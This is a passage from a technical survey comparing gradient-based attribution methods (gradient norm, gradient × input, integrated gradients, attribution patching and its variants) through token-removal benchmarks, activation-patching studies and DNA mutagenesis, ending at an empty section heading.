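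The test design favors the gradient norm in some ways. Replacing "#0" with "#1" reverses the prediction, so the output is highly sensitive to the planted tokens. In the ordered-pair rule, a signed method could reasonably give one of the two tokens a negative score, since "#1" in first place would indicate the other class, but the test counts this as a failure. The results also come from one training run per model. They are good evidence that a developer looking for simple shortcuts in a BERT classifier should try the gradient norm, but weak evidence about other models or questions.

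### Removing tokens from six language models

The benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026 covers six generative models: LLaMA-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion) and Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion). It uses 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which requires clues from several sentences. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation of a German talk.

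For each method, they replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word. The combined score gives a weight of one half to the 10% result, a third to the 20% result and a sixth to the 5% result. A more negative score is better. They then repeated the benchmark with padding embeddings as replacements. These are some of the results:

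| Model and dataset | Replacement | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Zero | −0.23 | −1.16 | −1.12 | −0.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.34 | −1.35 | −1.32 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Zero | −0.29 | −1.34 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.54 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Zero | −0.42 | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.69 |
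| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.63 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zero | −0.18 | −1.06 | −1.17 | −1.34 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.42 |

With zero replacement, integrated gradients did worse than gradient × input in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, about equally well in five, and better in one (Gemma-3 4B on translation). With padding replacement, they did worse in the four LLaMA combinations and about equally well in the other eight. Integration therefore rarely improved the ranking in this benchmark, and it took 20 times as many gradient computations.

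Integrated gradients led on Gemma-3 4B when zero vectors replaced the removed tokens, but not when padding did. They also used a zero vector as their reference, but this match is a poor explanation for the lead. Gradient × input also estimates the effect of setting an embedding to zero, so the match should help both methods. On LLaMA-3.2 3B, integrated gradients were far behind with either replacement. On Gemma-3 1B, they were far behind with zero vectors and level with padding, the opposite of what we would expect if the match explained their lead.

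A simpler explanation is that padding replacement barely distinguishes between methods on Gemma. On Gemma-3 1B with LAMBADA, all five methods in the benchmark scored −0.80 or −0.81. On translation with the same model, removing random tokens scored −0.85 and the best method only −1.04. With a test this weak, we can infer little about what caused a method's lead from the fact that it disappeared. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's alternation between local and global attention may favour different methods, but they did not test this.

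Liu and colleagues' benchmark ranked tokens by the length of the vector of dimension scores instead of the signed sum that gradient × input and integrated gradients usually use. A token that lowers the correct word's logit can therefore rank near the top, and removing it raises the output, which counts against the method. The large gradients near the zero reference may also distort lengths more than sums. The benchmark does not test completeness, the property that motivates integrated gradients. A fair test of the usual method would repeat the LLaMA comparison with signed sums and more steps.

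Changing the target made more difference on Qwen than changing the method. All three methods in the table explain the correct word's logit. Fisher Scope, which explains the whole predicted distribution without using the correct word, had a better average score than all three in 11 of the 12 combinations with zero replacement, though the margins were often small. Temperature Scope, which explains the model's confidence, had a clearer lead on Qwen2.5 3B with LAMBADA, scoring −1.55 with zero replacement and −2.24 with padding.

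Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that move the whole distribution are the ones its likely predictions depend on. A mismatch in the target could also contribute, because the benchmark measures log-probability, which, like Fisher Scope, ignores shifts shared by all the logits. Running gradient × input on the log-probability would help separate the two explanations.

They also compared the best Scope with the better of the two other methods for each model and dataset, and the Scope was significantly better in 10 of 12 cases. However, they chose the best methods using the same passages on which they tested the difference. This favours the Scopes, because there were three of them and only two other methods.

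### Scores as probabilities of keeping a word

Tests that remove a fixed percentage of tokens use only the ranking of their scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, evaluate the scores themselves by treating them as probabilities. In this soft ablation, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with probability 0.8 and otherwise becomes a zero vector. They measure how much the model's prediction changes using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

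Two earlier metrics use this procedure. Let D₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero, D_keep the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and D_remove the distance when they tend to disappear. Then

sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

Higher is better for both. But a method that gives every token a higher score keeps more words, which raises its sufficiency even if those words are not better evidence. On film reviews with Llama, the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients kept 18 to 21 words on average and had sufficiencies of 0.086 to 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and had a sufficiency of 0.132.

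Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that their average equals a target π. Suppose a method gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so it keeps two tokens on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.3, so the method now keeps 1.2 tokens on average. A second method that started with those squared values as its scores gets the same result for π = 0.3. Without the correction, the first method would have had an advantage merely because its scores were higher. Repeating the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the curve gives one number for each metric.

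An early version of the paper gives these averages over five datasets, from three random draws per text at each value of π:

| Model | Metric | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Sufficiency | 0.339 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.756 | 0.974 | 0.872 | 1.078 |
| Mistral 7B | Sufficiency | 0.348 | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.333 |
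| Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.405 | 0.401 | 0.373 | 0.548 |

The three gradient-based methods have similar results except on comprehensiveness for Llama. Random scores beat all three on both Llama metrics and on Mistral's comprehensiveness, so the table is poor evidence for preferring any of them. Huang and Chan suggest that features such as sliding-window attention make Mistral rely on many tokens, which would make random removal more damaging. That does not explain why random scores also beat the gradient methods on Llama.

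The later version raised the number of draws to 15 and added a model with 70 billion parameters. On this model, the gradient (0.603), integrated gradients (0.601) and gradient × input (0.595) all had better sufficiency than random scores (0.510). But for comprehensiveness, gradient × input (0.372) and integrated gradients (0.366) were still slightly below random (0.377), while the gradient was slightly above it (0.385).

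Integrated gradients also had too few steps for a fair comparison. Huang and Chan used 16, while Wang and Atanasova found that the completeness gap for Llama 3.1 8B kept changing until about 500 steps. Even with 16 steps, integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds to score one film review on Llama, compared with 0.63 seconds for the gradient.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary removal tests on three classification datasets. They removed tokens in steps of 5% of the text, highest-scoring first, and measured how often the predicted class changed. They then ran the reverse test, restoring the highest-scoring tokens first:

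| Model | Test | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Removal (higher is better) | 0.246 | 0.265 | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Restoration (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| Mistral 7B | Removal (higher is better) | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.238 |
| Mistral 7B | Restoration (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.224 |

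All three methods now beat random on average, most clearly when the test restores tokens. Gradient × input did best on Llama and about as well as the gradient on Mistral. So the rankings contained useful information that the soft tests on the same two models did not reveal.

### A benchmark that favours integration

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, obtained the opposite ordering from Liu and colleagues' LLaMA results. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model trained to follow instructions, and replaced tokens with zero vectors. Their disruption score is the area under the curve of the correct token's probability as they remove the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Their recovery score is the area when they keep only those tokens, so higher is better. The total is recovery minus disruption:

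| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Integrated gradients clearly outperformed the other two gradient methods on all three datasets. They also had the best scores on disruption alone, so the extra recovery test does not explain the difference from the earlier benchmark. On passage questions, for example, disruption was 17.92 for integrated gradients, 34.07 for gradient × input and 49.95 for the gradient.

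The choice of which tokens to remove may be part of the reason. For the passage questions and film reviews, Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the passage or review. For the factual sentences, they excluded special tokens. Integrated gradients from zero gave very high scores to the earliest tokens in the "Columbia" prompt. If the same happens in these tests, the restrictions would keep some of the earliest tokens out of the ranking. Running both versions of the test on one model would show how much this matters.

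The gradient's results also differ sharply between the two benchmarks. It did worse than random on two datasets here, whereas the gradient norm did far better than random in all 12 of Liu and colleagues' comparisons with zero replacement. How the gradient is reduced to one number per token could cause such a difference, as the test with planted clues in BERT showed. Combining results from different papers under the name "gradient" is therefore unsafe.

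Each of these three sets of comparisons from 2026 accompanied a new attribution method, whose developers chose the tests and settings. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for their own method for each dataset and model, using the same soft-ablation metrics they used to compare it with others. This tuning doesn't invalidate their results for the older methods, but small differences between carefully tuned and default methods deserve little weight.

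### What a removal test measures

The number of removed tokens can decide which method wins. Take a model in which either of two words is enough for most of the output, and a third word adds a little:

f = a + b − ab + 0.1c

With all three words present, the output is 1.1. The gradients for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 0.1, so gradient × input ranks c first. Integrated gradients, using a text without the words as the baseline, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so they rank a and b first.

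| Method | Drop after removing the top word | Drop after removing the top two words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |

Gradient × input better predicts the effect of removing one word, while integrated gradients better predict the effect of removing two. Each set of scores is correct for its own question. Liu and colleagues combine results for several percentages of tokens removed, which averages over such questions, so the weight given to each percentage helps determine which method ranks first.

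The result also depends on what replaces the removed token. Replacing "terrific" with a zero vector, a padding token or "adequate" changes the output in three different ways, and no method can rank tokens correctly for all three. On Gemma-3 4B with translation, gradient × input scored −1.17 with zero replacement and −0.43 with padding, although it gave the tokens the same scores in both tests. A developer who cares about a particular edit should use that edit in the test.

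Removing tokens can also create inputs so strange that the result is weak evidence about the original text. For Llama on a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, Huang and Chan report a comprehensiveness of 1.43 for integrated gradients, 1.78 for the gradient and 2.38 for random scores. A value above 1 means that setting some embeddings to zero moved the prediction further than setting all of them to zero, so the model was clearly reacting to more than the loss of information. These values also strongly affect the averages over five datasets.

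Soft ablation does not avoid this problem, although supporters of the earlier metrics argue that random, score-based removal keeps inputs closer to the training data than complete removal does. In the procedure that Huang and Chan use, each embedding still either stays whole or becomes zero. Only the choice of tokens is random, so each sampled input has the same kind of gaps that complete removal leaves.

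Removing a token also changes the model's attention to all the others. Huang and Chan also ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that removal changes only what the tokens contribute through those weights. On Llama, average sufficiency was then 0.582 for gradient × input, 0.575 for the gradient and 0.571 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.482 for random. This version separates the methods from chance more clearly, but it measures a modified network. To find out what the real model would do without a word, its attention has to be allowed to change.

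Removal tests should also include direct removal among the methods they compare. To predict which tokens will lower the output when removed, a researcher can remove each one in turn and rank the tokens by the results. Liu and colleagues did not include this ranking in their benchmark. The closest equivalent in Huang and Chan's tests is Value Zeroing, which sets a token's internal representations to zero and measures the effect. It had the best average on Llama in the ordinary removal test, at 0.286, but took about 45 seconds per film review. Gradient × input averaged 0.265 and took 0.63 seconds. Gradients are therefore most useful when texts are too long or too numerous for direct removal.

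### Scores from a randomised model

Saliency scores can also be checked without removing any of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the scores before and after. If the scores barely change, they cannot depend much on what the model learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, stayed much the same.

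Methods that multiply by the input can give misleading results in this check. Suppose two tokens have gradients of about the same size, but the first token's embedding has a length of 10 and the second's has a length of 1. Scoring tokens by the length of gradient × input will usually rank the first token higher in both the trained model and a randomised one, because of the embeddings rather than anything the later layers learned. Summing the signed scores across dimensions is less vulnerable to this problem because the scores can cancel differently after randomisation.

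Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran such checks on both text and images in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, and concluded that the image results do not transfer directly to text. Developers should therefore repeat the check on their own model with the score reduction they use. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because even scores that depend arbitrarily on the weights would change when the weights do.

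In the planted-clue experiments, Bastings and colleagues trained a second model without the planted rule, but used it only to confirm that it could not predict the labels. Scoring the same test texts with that model, as a control, would make the check more specific. If the gradient norm ranked the special tokens first for this model too, part of its near-perfect precision on BERT would come from the tokens' unfamiliar embeddings and not from the rule.

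## Tests against changes measured one by one: internal activations and DNA letters

Removal tests are hard to interpret partly because a text has no standard replacement for a missing word. Two kinds of experiment avoid this problem. In the first, researchers replace an activation (one of the vectors a network computes between its input and its output) with its value on a second prompt. In the second, they replace one letter of a DNA sequence with another. Researchers can measure the effect of either change with one forward pass, then compare it with gradient-based estimates.

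### Patching an activation

The first experiment is called activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, pair a prompt about which country Barcelona is in with a contrast prompt about Beijing. The experimenter runs the contrast prompt and saves the activation of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head. They then run the Barcelona prompt, overwrite that component's activation with the saved one, recompute the later layers, and record how much the target output changes. A large change means the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer.

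The contrast prompt supplies the reference values for the network's internal activations. Several studies cited in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) prefer it to zeros or noise because the network produces the replacement value on some actual input. The combination of activations can still be unnatural, since one component then represents Beijing while the rest represent Barcelona.

Each measurement takes its own forward pass, and large models have far too many components to measure them all. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

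estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the activation on the actual prompt, a′ is the activation on the contrast prompt, and g is the gradient of the target output with respect to a on the actual prompt. This is the formula for estimating token swaps, applied to activations instead of embeddings. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts.

Suppose a component's activation is (1, 2) on the actual prompt and (3, 1) on the contrast prompt. With everything else fixed, let the target output be

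f(a₁, a₂) = (a₁² − a₂²)/4

Patching raises the output from −0.75 to 2, so the measured effect is 2.75. The gradient at (1, 2) is (0.5, −1) and the change in the activation is (2, −1), so the estimate is 1 + 1 = 2. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because it ignores the curvature of f.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using these estimates as a filter, ranking the components by the size of the estimate and then patching them one by one from the top. Patching exposes any component whose estimate is too high, but a component whose estimate is far too low may never be checked. They therefore compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the components with the largest measured effects. On Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching did better than the alternatives they tried, which included patching random groups of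 components. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts. They compared ranks and present no evidence on how close the estimated sizes were to the measured ones.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for missing an important component, one of which is saturation in attention. An attention head scores a query vector from one token against a key vector from each token it can attend to. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. When only one key changes, the weight on that key is a sigmoid function of its score.

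Suppose the score is 6 on the actual prompt and −2 after patching. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. At a score of 6 the slope is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 44 times too small. A researcher who works down a list ranked by these estimates might never reach this key.

The solution is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use a gradient only for the rest of the network:

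estimated effect = (new weights − old weights) · gradient with respect to the weights

If the output rises by 2 per unit of attention weight, this gives −1.76, compared with −0.04 from ordinary attribution patching. Calculating the new weights for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other reason is that a component can affect the output by several routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 2 and its effect through a later layer is −1.8, so that patching changes the output by 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 11%, giving −1.998, the estimated total is 0.002, a hundredth of the real effect.

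Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a network with 10 layers, blocking the layer that carries the −1.998 leaves an estimate of 2. Blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other eight leaves 0.002. GradDrop divides the sum by 9 instead of 10 to allow for the component's own layer, giving (2 + 8 × 0.002)/9 ≈ 0.22. The result is close to 0.2 only by coincidence. If the two effects had cancelled exactly, GradDrop would still give about 0.22. The researcher would discover that mistake on patching the component, so accepting such false positives to avoid missing real effects is a good trade for a filter.

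The evidence for cancellation is suggestive but comes from few cases. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of the neurons that GradDrop moved up the ranking most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which implies strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes. Cancellation also depends heavily on the pair of prompts, and GradDrop helped less when the team averaged over many pairs.

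They call the method with both corrections AtP\*. It can still miss components, so they add a statistical check that patches random subsets of the components not ranked near the top. If effects roughly add up, researchers can estimate a component's effect by taking the average result for subsets that contain it and subtracting the average for subsets that don't. With enough subsets, they can put an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed.

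### Larger components and normalisation

Kramár and colleagues expect attribution patching to work best on small components, such as neurons and attention heads, because replacing a whole layer's output is a larger change, so curvature can cause more error in the linear estimate. A model also has few layers, so a researcher can often patch each one directly.

Later work confirms that the estimates can fail badly on larger components. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared estimated and measured effects for the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their own method, which replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation and needs no more passes through the network than attribution patching.

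Normalisation may be part of the problem. In the earlier example of the simplified layer x/‖x‖, the vector (3, 4) has a first normalised component of 0.6. If the contrast prompt gives (4, −3), a vector of the same length, the measured change in that component is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096) and the change in the vector is (1, −7), so the estimate is 0.128 + 0.672 = 0.8, four times too large. The estimate is wrong because the gradient accounts for a change in length, while the two vectors have the same length. If the researcher treats the denominator as a constant, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0) and the estimate is exactly 0.2.

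Kramár and colleagues pass on advice to fix the denominator in this way when patching large components, because the two activations then often have similar lengths but different directions. The correction is therefore better justified here than for measuring sensitivity to small changes, where it gives incorrect results.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapt integrated gradients to this problem. They score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another component's input. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, has 32,491 of them. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

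(z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

where z and z′ are the token embeddings of the actual and contrast prompts, z_u and z_u′ are the outputs of u on those prompts, L is the target output with its sign reversed, and ∇_v is the gradient with respect to v's input. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. With m = 1 it is ordinary attribution patching on edges.

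In the example with f(a₁, a₂) = (a₁² − a₂²)/4, averaging gradients removes the error. The gradient at the contrast activation (3, 1) is (1.5, −0.5), which gives an estimate of 3.5. The average of 2 and 3.5 is 2.75, the measured effect. However, this example changes only one activation, while EAP-IG moves all the token embeddings from one prompt to the other, so every other activation changes too. If the output is the product of two activations and both go from 1 to 0 between the prompts, patching either one alone lowers the output by 1, and the local gradient predicts this correctly. Averaging gradients along the path gives −0.6 for each activation with five steps and approaches −0.5 as the number of steps grows, so extra steps make these estimates worse.

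Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. The correlation between its scores and the measured effects was above 0.8, and always higher than for ordinary attribution patching. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the measured ranking. Its advantage was mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for the next test.

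That test looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform a task by itself. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges, gives all the others their values from the contrast prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. A result of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the contrast prompt. The results varied by task:

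| Task for GPT-2 small | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the right one of two names | Both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from measured effects exceeded 0.8 |
| Choose "he" or "she" after a profession | Both gradient methods exceeded 0.8 but were behind measured effects on circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Give an end year later than the start year | EAP-IG was ahead of attribution patching by about 0.1 on small circuits |
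| Name the country of a capital | EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 |
| Make a verb agree with its subject | Attribution patching's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Name the category of a thing | Attribution patching's circuit was only halfway to full behaviour at 2,000 edges |

For verb agreement, attribution patching gave too low a score to one essential edge, from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer. Without this edge, many of the other edges the method chose received no useful input, so a ranking that is good on average can still produce a useless circuit.

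Hanna and colleagues needed only five steps, and three would probably have been enough, whereas integrated gradients on token scores can require 500 or more. They suggest that fewer steps are enough because two similar prompts are much closer together than a prompt and a zero vector, and because choosing edges does not require an accurate integral. Averaging only the gradients on the two prompts is simpler and did about as well as EAP-IG or better on every task except verb agreement. Most of the benefit seems to come from including the contrast prompt's gradient rather than from following the path between the prompts.

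Averaging also makes it possible to use the KL divergence from the original prediction as the target. Its gradient is zero on the actual prompt, as it is for Fisher Scope, so ordinary attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. The gradient is nonzero at points between the two prompts. With this target, EAP-IG found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully reproduced the model's behaviour on the category task. Circuits based on measured effects did not, which led Hanna and colleagues to suspect that EAP-IG had left out important edges that work against the right answer.

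### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on several models with a standard set of tasks. For each method, they built circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the edges and measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. Each score below is this distance averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. In the first task the model chooses between two names, and in the second it answers multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

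| Method | Names: GPT-2 | Names: Qwen-2.5 | Names: Gemma-2 | Names: Llama-3.1 | Colours: Qwen-2.5 | Colours: Gemma-2 | Colours: Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Measured effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
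| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

All the gradient methods are far better than random. Averaging helps a lot on the names task with Qwen, makes little difference in most other columns, and hurts on the colour questions with Llama. Plain attribution patching also did better with Llama on a set of difficult science questions (0.18, compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the two averaged versions).

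The advantage of averaging is clearer on a second metric, which is higher when a circuit favours the right answer and can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that work against that answer. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report scores for the four models on the names task: 1.20, 0.26, 1.29 and 0.85 with attribution patching, and 1.85, 1.63, 3.20 and 2.08 with EAP-IG averaged over inputs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that this version of EAP-IG performs best on average across both metrics.

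The most surprising result in the table is that the measured effects did best on GPT-2 but much worse than their approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the measured effects because measuring takes so long. They also point out that a circuit test replaces many edges together, while each measurement replaces only one. A method can therefore estimate single effects imperfectly and still choose a better set of edges. This may also help explain why EAP-IG finds good circuits without having smaller errors, since its path changes everything at once. But a method that learns which edges to keep by considering many of them together did not come first either, so joint effects are probably not the whole explanation.

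The choice of replacement matters here, as it does in token removal. When attribution patching used average activations instead of activations from the contrast prompt, its distance on GPT-2's names task rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The test used the contrast prompt's activations, which favours scores computed with those same activations.

Arad and colleagues report that combining methods improved results in the shared task that followed. One team averaged the scores from attribution patching, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to keep. This raised the GPT-2 names score on the second metric from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team resampled the training examples, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and made other changes to how it selected edges. Its distances on the names task were no higher than EAP-IG's, but on Llama's colour questions its distance was 0.45, compared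 with 0.14 for EAP-IG. On this evidence, neither approach is a safe default, although an unstable sign is a warning that an average score may mean little.

### Correcting the estimates with measurements

Instead of averaging gradients, a researcher can add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

estimated effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example with the activation (1, 2), H has 0.5 and −0.5 on its diagonal and δ is (2, −1). The second term is ½ × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.75, which raises the estimate from 2 to the measured 2.75. The correction is exact only because the example is quadratic.

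*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests a second-order correction to attribution patching on language models. Rank correlations between uncorrected scores and measured effects ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B, and the correction improved them only slightly, if at all. It helped more near the cut-off for including a component. In GPT-2, attribution patching alone found 19 of the 20 attention heads with the largest measured effects. The head it missed ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved this head up to 12th, and the corrected top 20 contained the same heads as the measured top 20.

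The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 experiment, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error on the test prompts. Measuring those four exactly would take four extra forward passes and remove most of the error, but the researcher would need to know in advance which components to measure.

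Accurate estimates in one model are weak evidence that estimates will be accurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Before relying on a ranking, a researcher should measure a sample of effects in the model under study, including some with low estimates.

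### Every substitution in a DNA sequence

A DNA model might read a few hundred letters and predict how strongly a protein binds to them. Each position holds A, C, G or T, so it has only three possible substitutions. (RNA has U in place of T, and everything below applies to it too.) Running the model on every single-letter substitution is called in silico mutagenesis. This takes 601 forward passes for a 200-letter sequence, including one for the original, while the earlier 200-token text had about ten million single-token swaps.

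As in *HotFlip*, the model receives each letter as a one-hot vector, with a single 1 among zeros. The estimated effect of a substitution is g_b − g_r, the gradient for the new letter minus the gradient for the current one. One backward pass gives all 600 estimates.

Suppose a protein binds to a site with three key letters. The model's logit is −3 when none of them is present, and each one adds 3. A sigmoid turns the logit into a probability of binding. With all three letters present, the logit is 6 and the probability is 0.998. Replacing one letter lowers the logit to 3 and the probability to 0.953. In this example, integrated gradients start from a reference sequence with none of the key letters.

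| Method | Score of each key letter: probability as target | Score of each key letter: logit as target |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drop from one substitution | 0.045 | 3 |
| Drop estimated from the gradient | 0.007 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.317 | 3 |

With the probability as target, the gradient underestimates the measured drop by a factor of six, and integrated gradients overestimates it by a factor of seven. The integrated gradients score is still correct as a third of the difference in probability between the sequence and the reference. With the logit as target, all three methods agree because this model's logit is a sum of separate effects. A real model's logit usually isn't, but comparing methods on the logit removes the disagreement that the sigmoid causes.

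These measurements are exact only as descriptions of the model. If the gradient differs from mutagenesis, the gradient estimate is wrong. If either differs from a laboratory experiment on DNA, the model may be wrong, so laboratory data test the model and the attribution method together.

### The meaningless part of a one-hot gradient

In every real sequence, the four inputs at a position add up to 1. Raising all four together produces an input that no sequence can have, and the training data do not determine how the model responds to it. Suppose we add a constant c to a first-layer unit's four weights for that position and subtract c from the unit's bias. Exactly one of the four inputs is 1 in any real sequence, so the two changes cancel and the predictions stay the same, but all four gradients at the position can shift by the same amount.

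Majdandzic and colleagues proposed a simple correction in 2023, which is to subtract the average of the four gradients at each position. Here are two positions that both hold an A:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients for A, C, G, T | 5, 4, 4.2, 4.4 | 2, −1, −1, 0 |
| Estimated effects of changing A to C, G, T | −1, −0.8, −0.6 | −3, −3, −2 |
| Gradient × input, uncorrected | 5 | 2 |
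| Gradient norm, uncorrected | 8.83 | 2.45 |
| Gradients after subtracting the average | 0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 | 2, −1, −1, 0 |
| Gradient × input, corrected | 0.6 | 2 |
| Gradient norm, corrected | 0.75 | 2.45 |

Without the correction, both scores rank position 1 higher, although the model's estimated response to every substitution is larger at position 2. The correction reverses the ranking. It doesn't change the estimated effects of substitutions, because shifting all four gradients by the same amount leaves g_b − g_r the same.

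The corrected gradient × input score equals three quarters of the average estimated drop over the three possible substitutions. For position 1, the average drop is 0.8, so the score is 0.6. The corrected score is therefore a fast approximation to an average over in silico mutagenesis, with whatever error the linear estimates contain.

### Shuffled sequences as references

Choosing a suitable reference can remove the same problem from integrated gradients. On a path from all zeros, the sum of the four inputs at each position rises from 0 to 1, so the undetermined part of the gradient enters every score. If the reference is a real sequence, the sum stays at 1 along the path. A letter's score is then the average gradient for the actual letter minus the average gradient for the reference letter, so any shift common to both cancels. The points between the two sequences still don't correspond to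 any sequence, since a position can be 70% A and 30% G.

Researchers often use a shuffled copy of the input as the reference. Shuffling keeps the number of each letter but breaks up longer patterns such as binding sites, so the scores measure what the order of the letters adds to the prediction. A stricter shuffle also preserves the number of each pair of neighbouring letters. For example, AACAGA and ACAAGA both contain the pairs AA, AC, CA, AG and GA once each, but only the first contains the pattern AACA. Preserving pairs matters because some, such as CG in human DNA, are much rarer than others in real genomes, and a model could react to an unusual number of them.

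With a single shuffle, positions that hold the same letter in both sequences score zero. If the four letters are equally common, this happens by chance at about a quarter of positions. Averaging over many shuffles solves this problem. In a linear model with equally common letters, the average score is g_r minus the mean of the four gradients, which equals the corrected gradient × input score.

A shuffle can also create a new binding site by chance, or produce a sequence unlike anything in the training data. If the model responds strongly to some of the shuffled references, their average output is a poor estimate of the output for a sequence without the pattern. Checking the outputs takes one forward pass per shuffle.

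### What transfers to text

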